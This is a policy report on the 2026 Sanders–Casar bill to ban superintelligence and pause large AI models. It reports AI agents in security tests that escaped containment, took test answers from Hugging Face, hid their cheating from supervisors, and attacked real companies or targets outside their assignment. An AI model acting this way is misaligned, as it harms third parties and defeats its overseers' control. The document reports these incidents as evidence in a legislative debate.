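# Banning superintelligence and licensing advanced AI: who would decide what is too dangerous

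## Background: bans, licenses, agencies and advisory boards

Governments that want to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can choose among several legal tools, from banning it to requiring developers to publish what they know about their systems. Each tool requires someone with the authority to decide which AI is acceptable and which is too dangerous. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal department has safety rules in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Rival proposals would have the government test models, have it license private auditors, or let developers set the limits. American regulators of nuclear power and aviation have worked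 on a similar problem for decades.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly equals human performance across a broad range of tasks. A chess program that beats every human does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. More precise definitions differ. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ties the term in its charter to economically valuable work, while other researchers prefer batteries of cognitive tests, and no test is generally accepted. When OpenAI released its Astra model on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra could be powerful enough to count as AGI, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported. Such a claim cannot be settled by measurement without an agreed test. If a law used the term without defining it, whoever applied the law would have to decide what counts as AGI.

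Artificial superintelligence is AI that surpasses human cognitive performance across most domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book popularized the term, defined it more strictly as an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain. The *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, describes it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement's own press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), instead uses "most cognitive tasks". Some models could meet only the
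 second definition. For example, a model that outperforms every living person at mathematics, programming and legal research, but can't pick up an unfamiliar office job in a week as a new employee would, might already be superintelligent under the press release's wording but not under the statement's.

### Four kinds of legal duty

A ban makes an activity illegal for everyone, and no agency takes applications for permission. The United States has banned lead paint for household use since 1978, and a manufacturer cannot get an exemption by showing an inspector that it makes the paint carefully.

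A license is permission that someone must get from the government before starting an activity. For example, driving is illegal until a state has examined the driver and issued a license, and the state can later take the license away.

A duty to test requires a company to have its product examined, but not to get permission to sell it. An American toy maker must have a laboratory check a new children's toy against safety standards before selling it, but once the toy passes, no official has to approve the sale. A duty to disclose requires even less. A cereal company may sell a product that is one-third sugar as long as the label shows it.

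These tools differ in who decides what is too dangerous. With a ban, the legislature decides once, for everybody. With a license, an official decides case by case, and the applicant has to produce the evidence, so doubt normally counts against the applicant. With a duty to test, whoever picks the tests and the passing score makes the real choice. With disclosure, customers and the public judge for themselves.

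Actual laws mix the four. A duty to test works as a license if a government must approve the results before the product goes on sale. A pause is a ban with an end date or an end condition. An arrangement can also impose none of the four. For example, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release.

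Each of these tools requires the law to set a threshold, a measurable line beyond which the duty or ban applies. AI legislation uses four kinds of threshold.

- Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. The House version of the Sanders-Casar bill generally puts its line at 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, an amount that ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would get through in about twelve days.
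- Measured capability is what a model turns out to be able to do when evaluators test it. The tests often concern dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or, in an example that the trade publication MeriTalk takes from the bill, subverting commands to shut down.
- Company size is the developer's revenue, staff or number of users. California's 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.
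- Intended use is the job for which someone sells or deploys the system. European Union law classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk, while an AI opponent in a video game carries almost no duties.

### Congress, agencies and courts

American law rarely defines a technical limit in one place. Congress writes a statute, which may be general. For example, it might forbid the release of models with "dangerous capabilities" and instruct an agency to decide which capabilities count and how to test for them.

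The agency then fills in the detail by rulemaking under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It publishes a notice with the proposed rule, and anyone may send written comments. AI developers would surely comment at length on a rule that affected them. The agency reads the comments, must answer the significant ones, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. A final rule binds private companies much as a statute does. The process commonly takes a year or more, so AI models may have changed before the rule takes effect.

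Companies and others whom the rule harms can then challenge it in court. Judges ask whether the agency followed the required steps, whether it gave a reasoned explanation, and whether the statute allows such a rule. The last test has become harder for agencies to pass since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. For forty years before that, judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading. Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials* lists the cut in agencies' power to regulate under unclear statutes among a series of major decisions that constrain regulators. If Congress leaves a phrase such as "surpasses human cognitive performance" vague in an AI statute, a judge may ultimately decide what it covers, unless the statute clearly gives the agency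 the job of defining it.

### Departments, commissions and advisory boards

Congress also chooses what sort of agency gets the power. A cabinet-level department, such as the Department of Energy, has a single head. The president nominates that person, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss them at any time. An independent commission has several members with fixed terms, a structure Congress designed to give it some distance from the White House. The standard example was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and by statute the president could remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

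The Supreme Court ended that protection on June 29, 2026, when it held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limit on removing FTC commissioners violates the Constitution. President Trump had fired two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without alleging any of the three causes. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss those who use it on his behalf. It overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had been the legal basis for independent commissions. The three dissenters objected that the ruling unsettled more than a century of law and practice.

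Although the ruling concerns only the FTC, the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of commissions without cause. The Court counted issuing binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing in federal court as executive powers, and it is hard to see how an AI regulator could work without any of them. On the same day, however, the Court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission could hardly claim.

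The old distinction, in which the president controls departments but not commissions, no longer describes the law well. They now differ mainly in how many people must agree, since one person can make a department's decision but a commission needs a majority. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could still require a quorum, or a supermajority that would force the president's party to get a vote from a member of the other party. It adds that such requirements may slow an agency down or leave it unable to act.

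A federal advisory board can only give advice, which the agency may reject, unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. The Federal Advisory Committee Act governs most groups that Congress, the president or an agency sets up to get advice from people outside the government. Such a group may be called a "board", "council", "panel" or even "commission", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2024), so its name is a poor guide to its power.

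The Act does set rules for how committees produce their advice. Membership must be balanced in "the points of view represented", though when Congress creates a committee, it sets the balance in the law. According to *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee* (Ginsberg and Burgat, 2016), many of the roughly 1,000 committees operating at any given time must hold open meetings, give access to their records and file reports. These duties give outside experts some leverage, because if an agency ignores a public warning, there is a record of it. But Congress can exempt a committee from the Act when creating it, and a board that reviews secret details of AI models would be an obvious candidate for exemption.

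### Why the proposals came in 2026

Calls to slow AI development predate the 2026 bills. In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. In its *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), the Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

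The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist; and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The Institute has since reported 71,390 signatures on its website, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, said in Hardin's release that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, since a prohibition with conditions for lifting it works rather like a license that nobody has yet earned. But a license has an issuing office, and the Statement names nobody who would certify that scientists agree or that the public has consented. The Institute published a poll alongside it in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists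 agree that it is safe and controllable. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who favored the unregulated status quo, but people can reject the status quo without opposing a race.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks in an environment without direct internet access, and had reduced some of their usual refusals for the test. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and took test answers from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI attributed the break-in to the models' extreme focus on solving the test.

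On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps), and the staff on call let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). While the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI did not know they were there. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, which excluded the June warning, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

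The disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. The company reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations. The models did not have to break out of the test environment, because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran it, had mistakenly left internet access open, even though the instructions to the models ruled it out. Anthropic therefore considers the episode closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. That seems fair for most of the runs, but less so for the four in which an older model recognized that its target was real and continued the attack.

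In early August, Meta disclosed a similar case in which one of its models hacked another company during testing, again after a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google later confirmed that a Gemini model had gained access to three companies' systems during a test in May (Willison, 2026).

All of these intrusions happened during testing. OpenAI said that one of the models involved was a research prototype that it never meant to release. A law that required a license only for release would not have covered that model. A law that required testing, but set no rules for containing it, would have required more evaluations of the kind that went wrong. Drafters therefore have to decide whether such a law should start to apply at training, internal testing or release.

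In September, ten House members from both parties cited escaped agents when they urged their leaders to speed up pending AI bills, ExecutiveGov reported. Sanders' office said the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases made his bill necessary.

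## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: what it would prohibit

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause work on the largest models, and outlaw AI systems with certain traits that the sponsors treat as signs of approaching superintelligence. Sanders and Casar announced the bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. This account relies on the sponsors' summaries and on press reports, which disagree in places, including on whether some traits would be illegal or only count as warning signs.

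### The definition of superintelligence

The definition has two parts, and a system that meets either one is illegal. One part compares the system's abilities with those of people. The other covers any system that could overpower humanity.

The sponsors have published more than one wording of the definition. Sanders and Casar's short summary of September 3, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses the broadest. Their press release of September 23, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, is narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the definition in the bill text in words close to those of the press release.

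| | Sanders and Casar, September 3 | Release of September 23 (Orlando Advocate) | Bill text as Stan reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | "match or exceed" human performance | "exceeds" it | "beats" it |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" | "most domains or tasks" |
| Systems just short of the line | covered if they "can easily be modified" to reach it | not mentioned | not mentioned |
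| Power over humanity | can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" | can "destroy or disempower humanity" | can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
| Power over government | "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" | "overthrowing the federal government" | not mentioned |

Removing the word "match" makes the biggest difference. AGI by definition matches people, so the earlier wording would have permanently banned it as superintelligence. The later wording leaves AGI out of that ban. A company could build a system that does accounting, legal research and programming about as well as a competent professional, subject only to the pause and the department's rules. Such a system could still be very disruptive, since a company can run thousands of copies at once. A prosecutor might argue, however, that "performance" includes speed, so a system that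 only equals people in quality would still exceed them if it finished a day's work in a minute.

"Most domains" is also harder to meet than "a broad range". Suppose a court accepts a list of 100 cognitive domains, and a model beats people in 40 of them, equals them in 30 and does worse in the rest. Forty domains would normally count as a broad range, but not as most of the list. The result would also depend on who draws up the list, since mathematics, physics and chemistry could be three entries or one. The phrase "or tasks", which Stan includes and the release leaves out, would let both sides count tasks instead of domains.

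The September 3 summary also covered systems that someone could easily modify to reach the human level. Developers often hold a model back, for example by training it to refuse some requests or by selling it without tools such as a web browser. The phrase would prevent a developer from legally keeping a model just short of the human level if it could easily be modified to reach it. The later release omits the phrase, but the sponsors may not have deleted it from the bill, because press releases shorten legal definitions. There is stronger evidence that the bill itself requires a system to do better than people, because the Associated Press received the bill before other outlets and its report in the Los Angeles Times also uses "exceeds".

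The sponsors' wording was inconsistent from the start, so the change is not necessarily a concession to the AI companies. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release that Sen. Bernie Sanders' office issued the same day as the "match or exceed" summary, describes the targets as systems that "surpass human intelligence".

The second part of the definition no longer includes "undermining". A model that can break into a tax agency's computers or flood an election with false stories could arguably undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it. According to both Stan and the Associated Press, the bill covers only systems that could both plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A model that could write a plausible plan for a coup but had no means of acting on it would probably not be covered.

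None of these versions specifies which humans an AI system would be compared with. "Human cognitive performance" could mean that of an average adult, a trained professional or the best living expert. Current models already beat the average adult on most written exams, so the choice of comparison group may matter more than the choice between "match" and "exceed".

### The ban on precursor characteristics

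Casar told reporters that the bill would also ban AI systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The article lists three of these characteristics.

- The system can "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which means that it helps people do work they could not do as well without it.
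- It can deceive humans.
- It can modify its own functions.

Casar connects the last of these to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. He told reporters that the bill targets this process, according to Common Dreams.

The rationale for such a list is that nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists, but evaluators can look for these traits in earlier models. Accounts of the bill differ on what happens when evaluators find one. Casar describes a ban, but Stan reports that the section-by-section summary lists a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. Sanders' office said the bill would ban systems that can subvert shutdown commands, but according to the summary from the same day, the new department would supervise the removal of that ability.

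These could all be true of one bill. It might forbid companies to deploy a model with such a trait but let the department supervise repairs to models still in development. If it instead makes the trait illegal as soon as it appears, it puts careful developers at a disadvantage. Companies usually learn what a model can do only after training it, so thorough testing would produce evidence against the company that did it, while a company that tested little could claim ignorance.

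### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the sponsors announced the bill. The model is an example of how much these definitions depend on the judgment of whoever applies them.

Astra is much better at mathematics than almost everyone. It scored 97.6% on the 43 problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level questions, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A judge comparing it with the average adult, or even the average mathematician, would have to count mathematics against OpenAI.

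The results for learning unfamiliar games are less clear. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that passes information between a model and the test) and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working notes.

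This domain would count toward a ban under the September 3 summary, because changing the harness is an easy modification and 99.9% looks like a match for human performance. It would not count under the later wording, because Astra does not beat people with either harness.

OpenAI's systems also seem to still need people for longer work. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that its agents completed successfully required human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). A judge who compared Astra with ordinary adults in school and university subjects might well find that it exceeds them in most. One who compared it with experienced professionals in professional jobs probably would not. The second reading seems closer to what people mean by superintelligence, and on that reading Astra is legal. The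 September 3 wording, "match or exceed", was more dangerous for OpenAI because, if its president was right that Astra could count as AGI, it would have covered a product the company released that same day.

Evaluators can't directly test whether a model could overthrow a government, but they can test smaller abilities that such a plan would need. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others install) against targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%. Nobody had asked either model to do this. The result is alarming, but attacking simulated software companies is far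 from disempowering humanity. The bill as reported gives no rule for how many such abilities add up to the forbidden one, and a prosecutor would have had an easier case under "undermining".

Astra might have more trouble with the precursors, because the reported wording sets no minimum amount of any of them.

**Weapons uplift.** A competent chemistry tutor gives some uplift, so a judge would have to decide how much is too much, for whom, and compared with what. Developers already depart from the word's plain meaning. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet concluded that the model had not crossed the company's own threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The first finding alone would seem to satisfy Casar's description. OpenAI first applied its stronger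 biological safeguards in July 2025, to ChatGPT Agent, while saying it had no definitive proof that the model could help a novice. If it classified Astra on the same precautionary basis, the classification would be weak evidence in court of what the model can do.

**Deceiving humans.** On a literal reading, Astra almost certainly has this capacity, as does every chatbot of the past few years. During OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 in 2023, the model told a freelance worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve an "are you a robot" puzzle. A narrower reading would cover only models that mislead the people supervising them. OpenAI's agents did something like this during the Hugging Face break-in. Axios reported that they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. A prosecutor would need that kind of evidence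 about Astra itself to win a conviction on the narrower reading.

**Modifying its own functions.** A coding agent that can edit files can usually edit its own settings file, which is a trivial form of self-modification. Casar's recursive self-improvement, with no human input, is the extreme form. OpenAI's "automated research intern", announced on September 6 in *Research acceleration* (2026), falls between the two. OpenAI said it had built the system for well-defined tasks lasting a few days, and that people still set the research priorities.

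Read literally, the precursor list would cover far more than superintelligence, including chatbots that millions of people use at work. The sponsors evidently don't intend that. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Someone would have to narrow the list, in the statute or in rules made under it.

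### The pause and what ends it

The pause has a much clearer threshold. Stan reports that it would start at once and cover "advanced" systems, which the bill defines as those at or above 10^25 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2×10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above the threshold. The pause would therefore stop the next flagship model of every leading American developer.

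A developer chooses the amount of training compute before it starts, so it can't easily claim afterwards that it didn't know the law applied. But compute is only a rough guide to a model's ability, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to train equally capable models with less. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model in 2024 with about a third of the threshold amount, and the model roughly equaled the leading chatbots of a few months earlier. An American company could do the same during the pause. It's also unclear whether a company could keep training a model already above the threshold. If not, the pause might block repairs to the model's safeguards as well as improvements to its abilities.

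The pause has no end date. According to the sponsors' summaries, it would last until the new department is "up and running" and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Stan reports a slightly stricter condition, that the department be fully staffed. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

Meeting these conditions would probably take at least two years. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it did so by absorbing 22 existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to compete for scarce specialists with companies that pay far more. Its rules would then take a year or longer, plus time for lawsuits.

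The conditions also give the president a great deal of influence over how long the pause lasts. A president who supported the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty, while one who opposed it could quickly fill the department with like-minded officials, who could then issue permissive rules and declare the conditions met. Congress could prevent some of this by specifying in the bill the minimum that the rules must contain.

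### Penalties

According to the sponsors' summaries, anyone who violates the bans or the pause, or tries to circumvent them, could be imprisoned for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide describes the penalty as applying more narrowly, to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who violate the law recklessly. In ordinary criminal law, people act recklessly when they know of a substantial risk and go ahead anyway. On this description, an executive who ignored test results pointing to superintelligence could go to prison, while an engineer who followed the executive's instructions perhaps could not. An independent programmer who acted recklessly could also be imprisoned. The prohibition covers acquiring and distributing a superintelligence as well as developing and deploying one, so a company that bought one from a foreign developer would also be breaking the law.

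The bill's maximum prison term for building a superintelligence is shorter than the minimum for developing an atomic weapon, although its sponsors call the term "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". Section 2122 of Title 42 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly take part in developing an atomic weapon without government authority, and section 2272 sets the punishment at 25 years to life. A closer match is section 832 of Title 18, which allows up to 20 years for willfully helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons program. Both nuclear offenses require knowing or willful conduct, while the bill would punish people for a less guilty state of mind.

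The sponsors propose what they call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Tom's Guide instead lists loss of authorization to operate and forfeiture of intellectual property and assets connected with the violation. These penalties could be quite different. American companies get their corporate charters from states, usually Delaware, and a federal law that dissolved them would be unusual. If the bill means the new federal charter for AI work, a company such as Google could lose it and still sell advertising.

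For a company that does nothing but AI, the two are nearly the same. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up its right to audit public companies in 2002, after it was convicted of obstructing justice in the Enron scandal, and soon had almost no business left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. If an AI company lost its authorization over a disputed reading of "most domains", a later win on appeal would also come too late.

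### Is the definition too vague for a criminal law?

Those penalties make the loose wording a constitutional problem as well as a practical one. Under the Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee, courts strike down a criminal law if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids or prosecutors can enforce it more or less as they please. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened prison sentences for people previously convicted of crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime, such as burglary, and estimate how dangerous it was.

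A defendant under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cite the disagreements about Astra. The defendant would argue that an executive facing 20 years in prison cannot be expected to know whether a model exceeds humans in most domains when professional evaluators cannot agree.

But *Johnson* also helps the government, because the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a loose standard, such as "substantial risk", to what a defendant actually did. Juries routinely decide whether a driver was reckless, and a jury in a superintelligence case would likewise have a real model and its test results to judge. The phrase about systems that "can easily be modified" is harder to defend, because the jury would have to judge a model that nobody has built.

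The sponsors' best reply is that the department can make the definition precise by issuing rules. It could list the domains, name the tests and passing scores, and specify whether the comparison is with average adults or with experts. It could also let developers ask for a ruling before training begins. When a shop challenged a local law as vague in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court counted in the law's favor that regulations could narrow it and that businesses could ask in advance what it meant. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court let the attorney general temporarily add drugs to the list of illegal substances, so an agency may specify what a criminal law covers if Congress gives it enough guidance.

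This reply is good but incomplete. The rules would not exist when the law took effect, though the pause would make that gap less serious, since any developer close to superintelligence would almost certainly be above 10^25 operations and know it. Tests also go out of date quickly, which is a more lasting problem. When Epoch released the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, and fourteen months later Astra had solved nearly all of it. A department that started writing a rule around that test in 2025 might have published the rule just as the test stopped being useful. Precise rules would also let the officials who chose the tests, rather than Congress, decide what counts as superintelligence.

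### Supporters, critics and the bill's prospects

Several current employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times reported that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, said superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. He called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". The bill goes further by making the ban permanent, although Congress could later repeal it.

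The bill would take the decision to stop or pause development away from the companies. The sponsors' case for it relies partly on the companies' promises. Sanders' office pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if their safeguards proved inadequate, and claimed that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up.

The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on AI risks, declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach is necessary", according to Roll Call. Three weeks earlier, he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill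 would direct the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence projects abroad, but the pause would not depend on other countries joining.

Sanders compares this to Ronald Reagan's nuclear diplomacy with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison is a better argument for the negotiations than for the pause. Under their 1987 treaty, both countries destroyed missiles at the same time and could inspect each other's sites, whereas the bill would have the United States stop first.

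ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, opposed the bill on the day it was announced, before the full text was out. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake" that would cost Americans medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower prices. This objection is stronger against the pause than against the ban, because the pause would delay general-purpose models that companies could otherwise sell within months. Casar says he also expects medical breakthroughs from AI. The pause would not affect some specialized tools, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and which Google DeepMind trained with a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations.

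President Trump rejects the whole approach. According to Common Dreams, he told the United Nations General Assembly on September 22 that "we will only encourage superintelligence" and repeated his opposition to what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He sees AI as a race with China that the United States is winning. He also said he had directed his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, because "artificial" makes it sound fake. A court would still use the bill's own definition, but the new term could confuse voters about what Sanders and Casar want to ban.

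The Los Angeles Times thought the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker AI laws. The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it. As of December 2026, the latest report on its status is from Tom's Guide, which said in the autumn that it was still in committee. To become law in this Congress, it would have to pass both chambers and then get the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, before the session ends on January 3, 2027. Otherwise it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Sanders and Casar said in September that the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if the party won both chambers in November, but Trump could still veto it until his term ends in January 2029.

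## The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence and its advisory board

Once the pause ended, the Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide which advanced models American companies may build and sell. Its head, a cabinet secretary, would have to turn the bill's general phrases into tests that a model can pass or fail. The sponsors and reporters have described the department's powers in some detail, but its procedure only in outline. Where the bill has no rule, the general law on federal agencies would apply.

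### One model's path through the department

After the pause, a company that wanted to train a model with 10^26 operations, ten times the bill's threshold, would first have to send the department a plan. Roll Call reports that the department's rules would have to require these "pre-development plans", but does not list what goes into one. A company could usefully describe its computing power, its data center's security and the tests it intends to run. It could predict much less about what the model will be able to do, so officials would be judging the company more than the model.

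The company would then need permission to start. Tom's Guide calls this an authorization to develop or distribute a qualifying model, while Stan reports that any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter. These may be the same thing, or the charter may be for the company and the authorization for each model. If the AI charter works like a bank charter, which doesn't require the government to approve every loan, the department would examine each company closely once, and a company in good standing could begin its next model without new approval.

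Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington has proposed a separate bill that would clearly license companies. Every AI company operating in the United States would need a public charter similar to a bank's, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. That would include thousands of small firms that use far fewer than 10^25 operations.

The department would monitor models for dangerous capabilities during training. Developers save copies of a model at intervals, and officials could test those copies. The published descriptions don't specify whether officials would run the tests, work inside the company, or read what the company sends them. Relying on company reports would cost the least but provide the weakest oversight. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the Hugging Face break-in, and a regulator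 that depended on OpenAI's reports would have learned of it even later.

If the tests revealed a dangerous capability, the department would supervise its removal. Sanders and Casar give subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorized cyberattacks as examples. It is hard to confirm that a capability has been removed. A developer can train a model to refuse to write malicious code, but the knowledge usually remains in the model. Anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) can often undo the refusals with a little more training. The department would have to decide whether training a model to refuse is enough to count as removing the capability.

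The department would then inspect the finished model and decide whether to approve it. Roll Call says approval would be required before "public deployment", which might let a company use an unapproved model internally, for example to write the code for its successor. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times says only that advanced systems would need approval before deployment, which could include internal use. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere happened during testing, so requiring approval for internal use as well would be safer, but it would also slow research.

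No published description gives the department a deadline or explains what happens if it fails to answer. Until 2016, a company that notified the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of a new chemical could start making it after 90 days if the agency did nothing. Congress then required the EPA to reach a decision first, so if the agency is overworked, chemicals that the old rule would have let through are now held up. Because the Sanders-Casar bill requires approval, a model would presumably stay off the market until the department answered. A year's delay could hurt a developer almost as much as a refusal, since competitors abroad would have released better models by then.

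After release, the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, Tom's Guide reports. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Officials would have to find every copy, including backups, which they could not do if the company had already published the weights for anyone to download.

### Appeals

A company could challenge the department's decisions in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, unless the bill provides a different procedure. The Act requires agencies to decide license applications within a reasonable time and to give reasons when they refuse. Before revoking a license, an agency must normally warn the holder in writing and allow time to fix the problem. It can skip both steps if the violation was willful or if public safety requires it. The department would surely claim the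 safety exception in any serious case.

Destruction is the hardest order to appeal, because a court cannot bring back a deleted model. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let city inspectors destroy spoiled poultry without a prior hearing, since the owner could sue for damages afterward. That reasoning applies less well to a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, because the department could usually take it offline and keep the weights under seal while a judge decides. The sponsors might answer that nobody should try to store a superintelligence.

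The company would probably lose on technical questions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes but largely preserved deference to their factual findings. A judge could decide independently what "most domains" means and still accept the department's finding that a model beats people in them.

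People who think the department has approved a dangerous model would find it much harder to get a court to hear their case. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to looser rules on an abortion drug because the doctors who sued could not show that the rules had injured them. Someone who fears a future catastrophe would face the same objection. Lawsuits would therefore restrain a secretary who is too strict far more than one who is too lenient.

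### What Congress has decided and what it leaves to the secretary

On the published descriptions, the bill divides the main decisions roughly as follows.

| Decision | Made by Congress in the bill | Left to the secretary |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | A general definition and a permanent ban | The list of domains, the tests and the people to compare with |
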